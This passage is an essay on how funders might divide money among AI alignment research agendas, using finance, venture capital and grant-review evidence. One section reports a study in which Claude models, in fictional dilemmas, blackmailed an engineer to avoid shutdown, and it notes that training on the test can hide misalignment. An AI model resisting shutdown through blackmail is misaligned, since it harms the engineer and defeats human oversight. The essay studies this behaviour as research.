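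A third danger is that a system becomes safe enough for its developer to deploy but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a developer would gain 10 from deployment and lose 100 in a catastrophe, while society as a whole would gain 20 and lose 1,000. The developer will deploy the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society benefits only if it is below 2%. At 15%, nobody deploys it. If alignment research lowers the chance to 5%, the developer deploys the system and society loses 30 on average. At 1%, society gains 10 on average. Guest and colleagues called the range between the two thresholds a "dangerous valley". Progress that stops in this range is worse than none, which counts against spreading a small budget so thinly that no agenda gets far.

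The fourth danger is that the principal, the person or organization that an AI system serves, is malicious. For example, better alignment makes a system more useful to a government that wants to entrench its power. More alignment research doesn't solve this problem, so Guest and colleagues proposed keeping powerful systems away from malicious principals.

They still concluded that alignment work was extremely valuable, and expected that other measures could keep these dangers under control. They advised public funders to favour work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it increases AI systems' usefulness, partly because companies already have good reasons to pay for usefulness. They also suggested licences for deploying risky systems. In the example above, a regulator that refused any system with more than a 2% chance of catastrophe would reduce society's average loss from 30 to zero.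 Alignment research that lowered the chance from 15% to 5% would then do no harm, and later work could build on it. Licensing and alignment research are complements in this case, so a funder who considers only technical agendas may miss one of the best ways to increase their value.

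## No prices, no repeated trials and no fixed list of options

An investor who splits money equally relies on other people's work. Traders have already pushed the price of each share towards what it is worth, exchanges publish its return every month, and a stock index or pension plan supplies the list of things to buy. Funders of alignment research have no such prices, regular returns or ready-made list.

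### What prices do for an equal split

Suppose investors expect one company to be worth $110 in a year and another to be worth $330, and they want a 10% return on companies this risky. They will pay about $100 for the first and $300 for the second. If the second were on sale for $200, buyers would expect a 65% return and would bid the price up to about $300. The second company is worth three times as much, but a dollar invested in either is expected to earn ten cents. Someone who knows nothing about the two companies therefore gives up very little by putting half their money into each. Even a company close to bankruptcy can be a fair purchase, because its shares are cheap.

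A year of research costs about the same on a promising agenda as on a hopeless one. If one agenda reduces risk three times as much per year of work as another, it also reduces risk about three times as much per dollar. If seven out of ten agendas are hopeless, an equal split wastes 70% of the budget.

Some agendas cost more because they need far more computing power, and salaries rise when AI companies compete for the same specialists. But those salaries depend mainly on the specialists' value to the companies, which may have little to do with how much their work protects everyone else.

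The mispricings described in the first section stay small because traders buy whatever looks cheap. Nobody profits from spotting a neglected alignment agenda, so the differences between agendas can stay large for years. The lack of prices therefore weakens the case for an equal split.

Other funders can partly take the place of traders, because additional money does less good as an agenda's funding grows. Once large funders have matched each agenda's total funding to its promise, another dollar does about as much good on any of them, so a small donor can split equally without doing less good. This works only because the large funders did not split equally themselves.

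### Substitutes for prices

The simplest substitute is to ask experts which work looks most promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how far AI safety researchers agree about this. An AI model wrote 135 research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. Four of the ten scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

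Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Discussion alone did not help. Afterwards, researchers who had not talked to each other agreed 49% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only with researchers who felt strongly confident after the discussion, and they felt that confident in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. These proposals answered the same question, so they may have been unusually hard to tell apart. But agreement with confident researchers was no higher on proposals that answered different questions, at 64%, except when the confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, which raised it to 79%.

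Agreement is different from accuracy, and nobody has an answer key for proposals like these. Still, if two judges each pick the better proposal with probability p and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% then corresponds to a p of about 62%, and agreement of 68% to a p of 80%. In an earlier example, a funder needed to be right about 76% of the time before a 3-to-1 split did better than an equal one. On these figures, only the confident judgements would reach that threshold, and only narrowly. Even 80% is probably too high, because researchers who follow the same fashion will agree more often without being more accurate.

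Prediction markets turn opinions into something like a price. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%, and anyone with better information can make money by trading. Researchers have used these markets and surveys to forecast whether 103 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up in repeat studies. The forecasts were informative, though their accuracy varied between projects, and market prices were more accurate than surveys.

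These markets work because someone can settle the bets. Chen (2021) describes a market on 22 hypotheses in a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. A hypothesis counted as supported if the result went in the predicted direction and the Bayes factor, a statistical measure of the evidence for it, was at least 10. In another DARPA programme, forecasters assessed thousands of published claims, but the Covid-19 pandemic delayed the replications needed to check some of their forecasts.

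It is hard to write a rule like DARPA's for deciding whether interpretability helped prevent a catastrophe. If it didn't, there may be no survivors to collect their winnings. Even a contract certain to pay $1 in 20 years would be worth only 38 cents today at 5% interest, so traders would have little reason to correct small errors in its price. A market could more easily handle a question that can be settled sooner, such as whether debate will raise human judges' accuracy on a named test by a given date.

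A funder could learn from an excellent prediction market that one agenda is three times as promising as another. In a stock market, the more promising asset would also cost more, but a year of work on either agenda would still cost the same. The funder would therefore have a better reason to abandon the equal split.

Retroactive funding comes closer to a real market. A funder promises to pay for results once they have proved valuable, and investors finance projects now in return for a share of the later payment. Suppose the promised payment is $10 million, one project has a 30% chance of earning it, another has a 10% chance, and each costs $1 million to run. Ignoring interest and risk, investors would pay up to $3 million for the rights to the first project's payment and up to $1 million for the rights to the second's. At those prices, a dollar would earn the same expected return in either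 project, so an investor could split money equally between them without lowering that return. The first team would have $2 million left after its costs, which would draw more researchers into similar work.

Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, has run several rounds of retroactive funding since 2021, and much of the money has gone to software that people were already using. The judges in such a scheme have to be able to recognize success. In alignment, they might be choosing between several techniques that had all seemed to work on systems too weak to be dangerous.

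### One payoff instead of many months

The optimizers in the finance studies relied on monthly returns. The most important outcome in alignment is whether the world gets through the arrival of very capable AI without a catastrophe, and that happens only once. An optimizer that estimates each agenda's merit from past outcomes therefore has no data, so it could never meet the first section's condition on the number of months.

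A period without catastrophe is only weak evidence that a safety technique works. Suppose a good technique leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a poor one leaves a 5% chance. Someone who initially thinks the two are equally likely to be in use, and then sees ten years without a catastrophe, should still put only 60% on the good one. Researchers can't learn faster by provoking failures, as they would with a bridge or an engine. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that it would be unethical to test a system to failure when the failure could threaten civilization. Navaie also contrasts alignment with commercial aviation, where the target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Alignment lacks both the accident records and the well-defined types of failure that make such a target meaningful.

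All this defeats an optimizer that depends on past returns, but an expert's judgement can draw on other things, such as theory, experience with similar problems and small experiments. In finance it is possible to work out how much data a given level of judgement is worth. Let r be the correlation between an expert's forecasts and the assets' true mean returns, σ the monthly volatility of each asset, and τ the standard deviation of the true means across assets. If the assets' returns are independent, the expert's forecasts are as informative as the average of this many months of returns:

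M = (σ²/τ²) × r²/(1 − r²)

If returns have a volatility of 5% a month and true means differ by about 0.2 percentage points, a judgement that has a correlation of only 0.3 with the true means is as informative as 62 months of data. At a correlation of 0.5, it is as informative as 208 months, or about 17 years. The equivalent periods are so long because monthly returns are a very noisy guide to their average.

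An alignment expert whose judgements correlated with outcomes at 0.3 would be useful too, but nobody can measure that correlation without outcome data, which is missing. DeMiguel and colleagues tested estimates made from past returns, so their result doesn't show whether expert judgement beats an equal split. Without repeated trials, a funder cannot prove that a favourite agenda deserves more, nor can critics prove that the funder is guessing.

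### Test results as a stand-in for returns

Alignment researchers regularly produce smaller results, such as measurements of how often a model lies on a particular test. A funder who treats these like a stock's monthly returns faces two problems. Returns all come in the same unit, but there is no common scale for comparing a fall in a model's rate of lying with a new theorem about agents. A test score is also only related to what the funder wants, whereas a return is what an investor wants.

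More testing can't remove the second difference. Suppose the true merits of different agendas have a standard deviation of 1, and each test adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3. The tests also measure slightly the wrong thing, which gives each agenda's scores a fixed bias that varies across agendas with a standard deviation of 1. The average of nine tests then has a correlation of 0.58 with true merit. An unlimited number of tests would cancel the noise but leave the bias, so the correlation could never exceed 0.71.

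*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a bias from Anthropic's training. The researchers wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. On three tests of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. They then tried conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. These conversations resembled the test much less, but 3 million tokens of them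 (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like examples.

In separate automated audits, which put a model through a wider range of situations, training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall score. A funder who looked only at the test would miss this difference and conclude that both methods had almost solved the problem. The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained it on the test-like dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

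A research funder can copy finance's out-of-sample tests by withholding some tests from the teams it is comparing. This matters more in alignment because training on a test also makes it less useful to everyone else. Kutasov and colleagues call direct training risky because it can hide misalignment without removing much of it.

A held-back test may still fail to measure what matters. Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved in none of the dilemmas, but Kutasov and colleagues say this does not guarantee safety. Anthropic is just as cautious about the experiment in which AI agents competed to fix alignment failures, and describes such evaluations as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

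Few outsiders check the results either. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers is a small sample, so the true share of papers with such checks could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations, but a funder who compares agendas by their published results is still mostly relying on what each team reports about itself.

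AI systems could make the smaller trials much cheaper. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments in eight machine-learning tasks, including protecting models against adversarial prompts. The model being tested proposed an experiment, a separate AI system coded and ran it, and the model used the result to choose the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. At least two human experts worked on each task under the same conditions.

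Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, so $100,000 would pay for about 355 attempts by the model or 11 by experts. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models' accuracy was about halfway between that of simply repeating the previous score and the best that random variation allows. Better predictions would let researchers skip some trials.

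However, the tasks all came with a fast and reliable score, which many alignment problems lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and how it was calculated on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more. With so few tasks, that drop could be due to chance. The benchmark also gives the researcher a problem, so it doesn't measure the ability to choose one, which is what a funder needs.

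Models have done less well without a score to aim for. Baig and colleagues built a benchmark from the 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher had a strong and clear preference. Other researchers agreed with those preferences 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others, including Claude Opus 5, were close to chance. Opus 5 does choose experiments well when it can see a score, as its expert-level result in *TasteVal* shows.

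AI will therefore probably speed up the most measurable agendas first. A funder who rewards visible progress would move money towards them, whether or not they matter more. If safety also depends on an agenda with no clear measure of progress, the money should move towards that agenda instead, as in the earlier example of a fast and a slow agenda that were both necessary.

### Who draws up the list?

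Suppose a funder divides a budget equally among interpretability, debate and theory. Someone then points out that interpretability is really four agendas. The list now has six entries, so an equal split gives interpretability two thirds of the money instead of one third, even though nobody has learned anything about which research works.

If the three original families had equal weights and logarithmic returns, the new split would need 26% more money to do as much good as the old one. But the longer list might be right. The four kinds of interpretability should count as four options if each is as valuable as debate and work on one doesn't use up the opportunities in another, and as one option if they are four ways of pursuing the same opportunities. The funder therefore needs to know something about returns to decide how many entries to list, although an equal split was supposed to make that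 knowledge unnecessary.

In finance, a company that splits into two firms also doubles its share of an equally weighted portfolio, although its share of a portfolio weighted by market value stays the same. Prices limit the harm, since a dollar invested in either new firm should still earn a fair return.

A list of options can strongly influence savers who have no firm views of their own. Thaler and Benartzi (2001), in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans*, found that some people divide their retirement contributions evenly across whatever funds their employer's plan offers. According to Chicago Booth's *Getting the Right Asset Allocation Mix*, one large American plan for years offered only a bond option and a stock option, and about half of its members split their money equally between the two.

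Thaler and Benartzi also sorted 170 plans into three groups by the proportion of their funds that held stocks.

| Group of plans | Stock funds as a share of the menu | Share of savings in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 37% | 49% |
| Medium | 65% | 60% |
| High | 81% | 64% |

If savers had split their money exactly equally among the funds, the two columns would be identical. From the low group to the high group, stock funds' share of the menu rises by 44 percentage points and the share of savings in stocks rises by 15. The researchers calculated that a rational investor's share should rise by only 3 points, from 50% when a third of the funds are stock funds to 53% when 87% are.

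Employers might have chosen menus to suit what their workers already wanted. To check, Thaler and Benartzi looked at a company that changed its menu twice. Its employees put more into stocks after it added stock funds, and again after it dropped a bond fund. *Individual Account Investment Options and Portfolio Choice*, which followed a set of plans over time, also found that the mix of funds on the menu had a significant effect.

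The largest study, *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans* (Huberman and Jiang, 2006), found much less of this effect in the records of more than 570,000 savers. Most used only three or four funds, however many were available, and fewer than 1 in 200 used them all. Among new savers who chose two to five funds, about a third divided their contributions roughly equally among the funds they had chosen. The share of stock funds on the menu was related to savers' stock holdings in plans with ten funds or fewer, but not in larger plans.

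Research funders probably behave more like Huberman and Jiang's savers than like people who invest in every available option, since no funder gives money to every agenda ever proposed. If a funder shortlists five agendas and gives each 20%, it used most of its judgement in choosing the shortlist, so calling the result an equal split makes it look more neutral than it is.

### Two lists of alignment agendas

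Published lists of alignment research differ enough to make the lack of a fixed set of options a practical problem. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by the research consultancy Arb Research, arranges 74 agendas under seven headings. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, published by a team at Anthropic in 2025, has 15 topics under six headings. A funder could divide a budget equally among the entries in either list, or equally among the headings and then equally within each one.

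| Topic | Shallow review, by entry | Shallow review, by heading | Anthropic, by entry | Anthropic, by heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 19% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| AI control | 1.4% | 0.6% | 20% | 17% |
| Using AI to supervise or align AI | 7% | 14% | 27% | 17% |
| Theory | 12% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Systems of many AI agents | 8% | 14% | 7% | 8% |
| Unlearning | 1.4% | 0.6% | 7% | 8% |

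AI control means using a model that might be misaligned, with safeguards strong enough to prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one. Unlearning means trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. It is the easiest row to compare because both lists have a single entry for it under nearly the same name. With a budget of $10 million, one of the four equal splits would give unlearning about $57,000, and another would give it $833,000.

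The other rows depend on how the topics are matched. Anthropic's section on control covers several kinds of monitoring that the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists separately. Adding those entries to control raises its share of the review from 1.4% to about 5%, a quarter of its 20% share of Anthropic's list. Interpretability has a smaller share of Anthropic's list partly because Anthropic didn't try to outline the field there and referred readers to its interpretability team's blog instead. Theory has no entry on Anthropic's list, although the list mentions game theory as a possible source of ideas for governing groups of AI agents.

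Neither Anthropic's list nor the *Shallow review* was meant as a budget. Anthropic's authors compare their list to a tasting menu, say it is not comprehensive, and include many directions they would like others to pursue because they lack the capacity themselves. The *Shallow review* describes what people have been working on, and mostly covers work far enough along to appear in papers and blog posts. Both approaches are sensible, but a funder who based an allocation on these lists would get different shares from each.

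A third list would produce another split. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) begins with a five-part chapter on risk assessment and a three-part chapter on building trustworthy systems. Dividing resources equally among chapters would give both topics the same share, while dividing them equally among parts would give risk assessment two thirds more than trustworthy systems.

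Entries on the same list also vary widely in size. The *Shallow review* links to 57 pieces of work under its entry for attacks on current models, but only two under Scientist AI. What it calls iterative alignment covers most of the ordinary training that companies use to improve their models' behaviour. More than 500 people work on this, but it takes up only two entries. An equal split across entries would also give "Other interpretability", a miscellaneous category, as much as the entry for debate.

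The reviewers acknowledge that they relied heavily on their own judgment. According to their *Methodology* page, an agenda may be held together by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders". They split and merged many agendas, and asked an AI system to revise the categories, without much success. They also replaced the previous year's main division, between controlling and understanding AI, with one between methods that treat a model as a black box and methods that look inside it. In the first edition, the *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, evaluations and interpretability shared a heading. By 2025 each had its own, so a funder who divided money equally among the headings would have given the two areas two shares instead of one.

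If funders divided money according to a list of agendas, researchers would have a reason to influence the list. A team that renamed its two projects as two agendas could double its funding. Funders can avoid this by using additive weights, so that if an agenda with weight 2 splits in half, each half gets a weight of 1 and everyone else's share stays the same. Dividing money in proportion to the number of researchers on each agenda has the same advantage, but it would reinforce whatever is already popular. Grouping agendas by shared assumptions, as in the previous section, also helps, since four agendas that succeed or fail together would share one portion.

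No list includes agendas that nobody has thought of yet. The *Shallow review* describes emergent misalignment as a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of work, and links to 17 pieces of that work from a single year. A funder who had split the whole budget equally among the agendas on the previous year's list would have had nothing left for it. Holding back part of the budget would solve that, but the funder would have to decide how much without knowing what the money would be for.

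## What heavy-tailed impact does to the case for spreading

One agenda could turn out to matter more than all the others put together. Venture capitalists expect similarly unequal results from their investments, with most returning little and a few making up for the rest. Investors who share this expectation still disagree about how widely to spread their money. Some conclude that they should back as many companies as possible, so as not to miss the exceptional one, while others conclude that they should back only the few that look exceptional.

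### Pareto tails

In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are rare but account for much of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x is

P(X > x) = x^(−α), for x of at least 1

The impact of one agenda, measured in multiples of the smallest impact it can have, could follow a Pareto distribution. The tail index α sets how quickly large values become rare. When α is 2, one draw in 10,000 exceeds 100, and when α is 0.5, one in ten does. The mean is α/(α − 1) if α is above 1. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the average of a growing number of draws tends to keep rising and never settles.

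Suppose a funder divides a budget equally among n independent agendas with this distribution, and the result is the average of n draws. An average above some very high level x almost always comes from one enormous draw, because two at once are much less likely. Since the funder holds only 1/n of each agenda, that draw has to exceed nx. But any of the n agendas could supply it, so the chance is about

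n × (nx)^(−α) = n^(1−α) × x^(−α)

Splitting the budget multiplies the probability of an extreme result by about n^(1−α), because the funder makes more attempts but each one needs a bigger success.

| Tail index α | Mean | Chance that one agenda exceeds 100 | Effect of splitting among four on the chance of an extreme average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | infinite | 10% | doubles it |
| 1 | infinite | 1% | almost none |
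| 1.3 | 4.3 | 0.25% | cuts it by a third |
| 2 | 2 | 0.01% | cuts it to a quarter |

When heavy-tailed results add up, one large success makes up most of an extreme total, so they behave much like results under the best-shot rule. The weakest-link rule, where the outcome is the smaller of two results, makes the tail thinner. If the agendas get shares s₁ and s₂, the chance that the outcome exceeds a threshold x of at least 1 is (s₁s₂)^α × x^(−2α). The tail index doubles because both results must be extreme for the outcome to be extreme. The chance is highest when the shares are equal, whatever the value of α.

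### When the mean is infinite

When the tail index is 1 or less, splitting helps at moderate thresholds as well as extreme ones. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves that a weighted average of independent, identical Pareto variables with infinite mean is more likely than a single one to exceed any given threshold above 1.

The case of two variables with α = 1 shows why. Their average exceeds x whenever either of them exceeds 2x − 1, because the other is at least 1. The chance that at least one of them does so is

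1 − (1 − 1/(2x − 1))² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)²

For every x above 1, this is greater than 1/x, the chance that a single variable exceeds x. At x = 10 it is 10.2%. Including the cases where both variables are fairly large raises it to the true figure of 11.5%, compared with 10% for a single variable.

Spreading can increase risk when the heavy-tailed variables are losses. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, cite estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for the tail index of losses from nuclear accidents. In a model with tails this heavy, an insurer that covers a tenth of each of ten such risks is more likely to lose any given large amount than one that covers a single risk in full. It pays a smaller share of each accident but faces more accidents. Some alignment work could backfire, and if the harm had a tail this heavy, small stakes in many dangerous agendas would be worse than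 a full stake in one.

For gains, the same inequality favours spreading. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extends it to comparisons between two diversified portfolios. Whatever the threshold, the more equal portfolio is more likely to exceed it, so an equal split is best and adding another identical option always helps, even if the investor doesn't dislike risk. The result also holds if each option yields nothing unless some rare event occurs, provided the events are equally likely. This is closer to research than a model in which every project achieves something.

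This argument for 1/N assumes that the options are identical. It seems better than the argument from finance because it needs neither estimation error nor an aversion to variance. But if one agenda has a heavier tail than another, moving money from the lighter-tailed agenda to the heavier-tailed one improves the portfolio, and the theorem doesn't determine how much to move.

Not every distribution with an infinite mean behaves this way. The St. Petersburg lottery pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. The average of two lotteries is at least as likely as a single lottery to reach any given amount, but with three, the chance of averaging at least $8 is 23.8%, compared with 25% for a single lottery. Vincent (2026), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, has since found conditions that an investor can check for one particular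 set of weights. These conditions extend the theorem to some distributions where it fails for other weights.

### Risk reduction has a ceiling

No result of this kind can hold when the mean is finite. For a quantity that is never negative, the mean equals the area under the curve of P(X > x). Splitting a budget among identical options leaves the mean unchanged, but if the average were more likely than a single option to exceed each threshold, the area under its curve, and therefore its mean, would be larger. So if splitting raises the chance of exceeding some thresholds, it must lower the chance of exceeding others.

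When the mean is finite, splitting reduces variability without changing the mean, as Vincent shows by comparing a split portfolio with one option picked at random. Chen and colleagues (2025) add that an investor who maximizes expected utility will prefer more spreading for all independent, identically distributed gains with finite means only if the investor is risk-averse. A funder who is indifferent to variance therefore has no reason to spread unless returns diminish or one of the other reasons given in an earlier section applies.

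Risk reduction always has a finite mean. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, no agenda can lower it by more than 20 percentage points. The theorem for infinite means therefore does not strictly apply to a funder who wants to make catastrophe less likely.

An infinite-mean model may still be a fair approximation below the ceiling. The amount of money in the world is finite too, but Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models of financial losses, arguing that they often fit the data better and that adding an upper limit can give misleading results. Suppose the smallest useful result lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, and the ceiling is 20 points, or 2,000 times as much. Chen, Hu and colleagues' result for capped payoffs implies that, for two identical agendas with α of 1 or less, an equal split is at least as likely as a 3-to-1 split to exceed any threshold between 0.01 and 5 points.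 But both splits have the same expected reduction in risk, so a funder who cares only about the expected reduction is indifferent between them.

The expected value also depends heavily on the ceiling. If α is 0.5, the expected reduction in this example is about 0.88 points, and half of it comes from a 2.2% chance of hitting the ceiling. Lowering the ceiling from 20 points to 5 would halve the expected value. Someone who watched 20 such projects would have a 64% chance of seeing none reach the ceiling, and would then probably rate the whole class far too low.

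Heavy tails make estimation error worse. When the variance is finite, four times as much data halves the typical error in an average. With a tail index of 1.3, halving the error takes about 20 times as much data. This strengthens the argument from finance for spreading, at least against a funder who ranks agendas by their average past results.

### Unequal results and recognizable winners

Impact can turn out very unequal without anybody being able to tell beforehand where it will come from, as with lottery tickets. People often confuse unequal impact with predictable impact.

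Suppose one of ten agendas is worth 100 per unit of money, the others are worth 1 each, and the budget is ten units. If nobody can tell which is which and returns are constant, an equal split produces 109, which is also the average result of putting everything into one agenda picked at random. If the funder can recognize the best agenda, putting the whole budget into it produces 1,000. Even a 20% chance of picking it, double the chance from guessing, raises the expected result to 208.

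Diminishing returns strengthen the case for breadth. If the value of an agenda grows with the square root of its funding, the equal split still produces 109, but concentration produces at most 316. Betting everything on one agenda then beats the equal split only if the funder has at least a 34% chance of picking the winner. So inequality favours breadth when returns diminish and winners are hard to recognize, but it makes spreading very wasteful when winners are easy to recognize, because most of the money goes to agendas that achieve almost nothing.

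### What venture capital shows

Much of the case for spreading venture capital across many start-ups comes from AngelList, which runs a platform for investing in them. AngelList has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it charges fees on these investments and has offered a fund that invests broadly across them.

*Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (Othman, 2019) recommends that seed investors, who supply some of a company's first outside money, back every credible deal, because missing the best one could cause "theoretically infinite" regret. In simulations of ten-year periods, fewer than 10% of investors beat an index of all the deals, even when they had some skill. Othman goes further in Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019) and argues that any selective policy short of perfect foresight will eventually do worse than the index.

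If the mean return is infinite, an investor who keeps skipping deals will eventually skip one that outweighs everything else. With a finite mean, this need not happen, and a selective investor with real skill can stay ahead forever.

AngelList's own data don't settle which case applies. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, examined 1,808 early investments and fitted a power law to those that had made money. The fitted exponent for the density of returns was 2.3, which corresponds to a tail index α of about 1.3. That implies a finite mean, but the sample included some later rounds, and seed deals alone might have a heavier tail.

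The tail estimate also depends on very few companies. Only 1% of the profitable investments, at most 18 companies, had returned 22 times the money or more. An estimate of 1.3 from 18 observations would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.9, which includes values that imply a finite mean and values that imply an infinite one. A lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean, fitted the returns closely up to about ten times the money. Othman rejected it because it made the best investment, which returned over 100 times the money, virtually impossible.

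Othman then simulated investors who picked ten of the 1,808 deals at random. An equal stake in every deal beat 66% of them before fees and 74% after fees. Breadth did not raise the average return before fees, because the average ten-deal portfolio earns exactly what the whole market earns. Most portfolios fall short of that average because a few hold a huge winner and pull it up. That is a good reason to diversify for an investor who needs to avoid a bad decade, but not for a funder who cares only about the expected total. The simulated investors had no skill, so the exercise cannot show whether skill would have helped.

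Data on venture returns can overrepresent successful companies, because investors usually learn a private company's value only when it raises more money, gets bought or goes public, and successful companies do these things more often. In an older set of venture investments, correcting for this selection bias lowers the estimated mean return from 698% to 59%, and the standard deviation from 3,282% to 107%. A lognormal distribution describes those returns well. Othman's sample left out companies whose valuation had not changed, so it may have a milder form of the same bias. Histories of successful research agendas also have this bias, since failed agendas leave little to write about.

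*Are "Consensus" Seed Rounds Better?* (Othman, 2025) provides better evidence on recognizing winners. It followed more than 6,000 first funding rounds from 2015 to 2021, including those of companies that later stalled. Othman sorted each year's companies into ten groups by valuation. By November 2025, 42% of the most expensive group had risen in value by at least a tenth, compared with 29% of the cheapest. But returns of at least ten times the money showed no pattern across the groups, with the most expensive ranking fifth and the cheapest sixth.

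Investors may be able to spot an exceptional company and still gain no advantage from buying it because, as with shares, those who correctly see that a company has more potential also pay more for it. Othman draws a similar distinction between better companies and better investments.

Investors pay more for a startup that looks more promising, but a research funder pays no such premium for a better agenda. AngelList's evidence that winners are unpredictable is therefore weaker evidence for research than it seems.

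Evidence about investors' own convictions is a little more relevant. In *The Truth About Check Sizing*, Othman (2025) looked at more than 15,000 seed investments and found no consistent skill in deciding how much to put into each. Fund managers' smaller investments did better than those of their usual size. Othman presumes the smaller investments were made in rounds with little room for these managers. If so, they may have wanted to invest more.

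AngelList's advice also stops working for weaker start-ups, because their prospects fall faster than their prices. Below what Othman calls the "credible deal threshold", investing in everything no longer raises average returns, so somebody still has to judge which deals are credible. Similarly, backing research agendas equally could be sensible after a good screening process, but would be much harder to defend without one.

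### How unequal is research impact?

Some of the closest evidence comes from 2007 work by Silverberg and Verspagen, cited by Chen and Wang, that put the tail index of financial returns from some technological innovations below 1. If research impact were distributed like those returns, a few projects would account for most of the total, and the average impact of past projects would be little help in predicting the impact of the next.

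These figures measure profit, which depends on the size of a market and on whether a company can keep competitors out. An alignment technique could be extremely valuable without earning much money, and a profitable one could do little for safety. The estimates also depend on a small part of the data. A common method uses only the largest 1% to 5% of observations, which is at most 50 in a sample of 1,000 innovations. The figures are good evidence that payoffs from innovation can be very unequal, but they don't give a tail index for alignment research.

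In 2022 some AI safety researchers argued on theoretical grounds that research impact is likely to be unequal because it is the product of several factors, which might include the importance of the problem, the quality of the idea, technical skill, clear writing and good timing. Because these factors multiply, research that is strong on all of them has far more impact than research that is strong on most.

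In a simple model, a project's impact is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be 2 or 0.5. One project in 32 has a 2 for every factor and so an impact of 32, compared with an average of about 3.05. These projects, the top 3%, produce 33% of the total impact. If the factors were added instead of multiplied, the top 3% would produce only 5%.

Multiplication alone doesn't make the mean infinite. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a normal distribution, so the product tends towards a lognormal, which has a finite mean. The argument therefore supports very unequal impact, but not the infinite mean required by the theorem that an equal split is best for everyone.

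It also shows how judgement can help even when winners are hard to predict. Suppose a funder can see two of the five factors in advance, perhaps the importance of the problem and the team's technical skill, and picks a project that is good on both. Its expected impact is 7.8, more than two and a half times that of a project picked at random. It still has only a one-in-eight chance of being among the top 3%, so the funder will usually miss the best projects.

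It is uncertain whether alignment funders can observe even two factors. The low agreement that Baig and colleagues found doesn't settle the question, because their AI-written proposals hardly varied in the importance of the problem and had no teams to assess. The factors funders can observe may also be traits of researchers rather than of agendas. If skill and judgement account for most of the differences in impact, a funder could reasonably spread money across many agendas while concentrating it on the strongest researchers within each.

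## Evidence from research funding in other fields

Alignment funders resemble science agencies more than they resemble investors. Science agencies pay roughly what a project costs, however promising it looks, and a few of their projects produce much of the benefit. They have kept records for decades, so researchers can check whether experts recognized the best projects beforehand and whether spreading money widely produced more benefit than concentrating it.

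### Can reviewers pick the better projects?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, sends each grant application to a committee of scientists in the relevant field. Each application receives a percentile score, where 0 is the best, and the agency funds applications roughly in order of score until the money runs out.

Two economists matched the scores of 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers and patents that followed. As with venture capital, the results were very unequal. By 2013 the median grant's papers had 116 citations, while the average was 291. The economists compared grants that the same committee had scored in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's publications, career stage and institution. A score ten points worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 22% fewer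 papers among the most-cited 0.1%. The committees were therefore, if anything, better at identifying exceptional work than ordinary work. This is evidence against the common worry that committees mark down the boldest ideas, although the data include only funded grants.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, found scores much less predictive in the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. In pairs of one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

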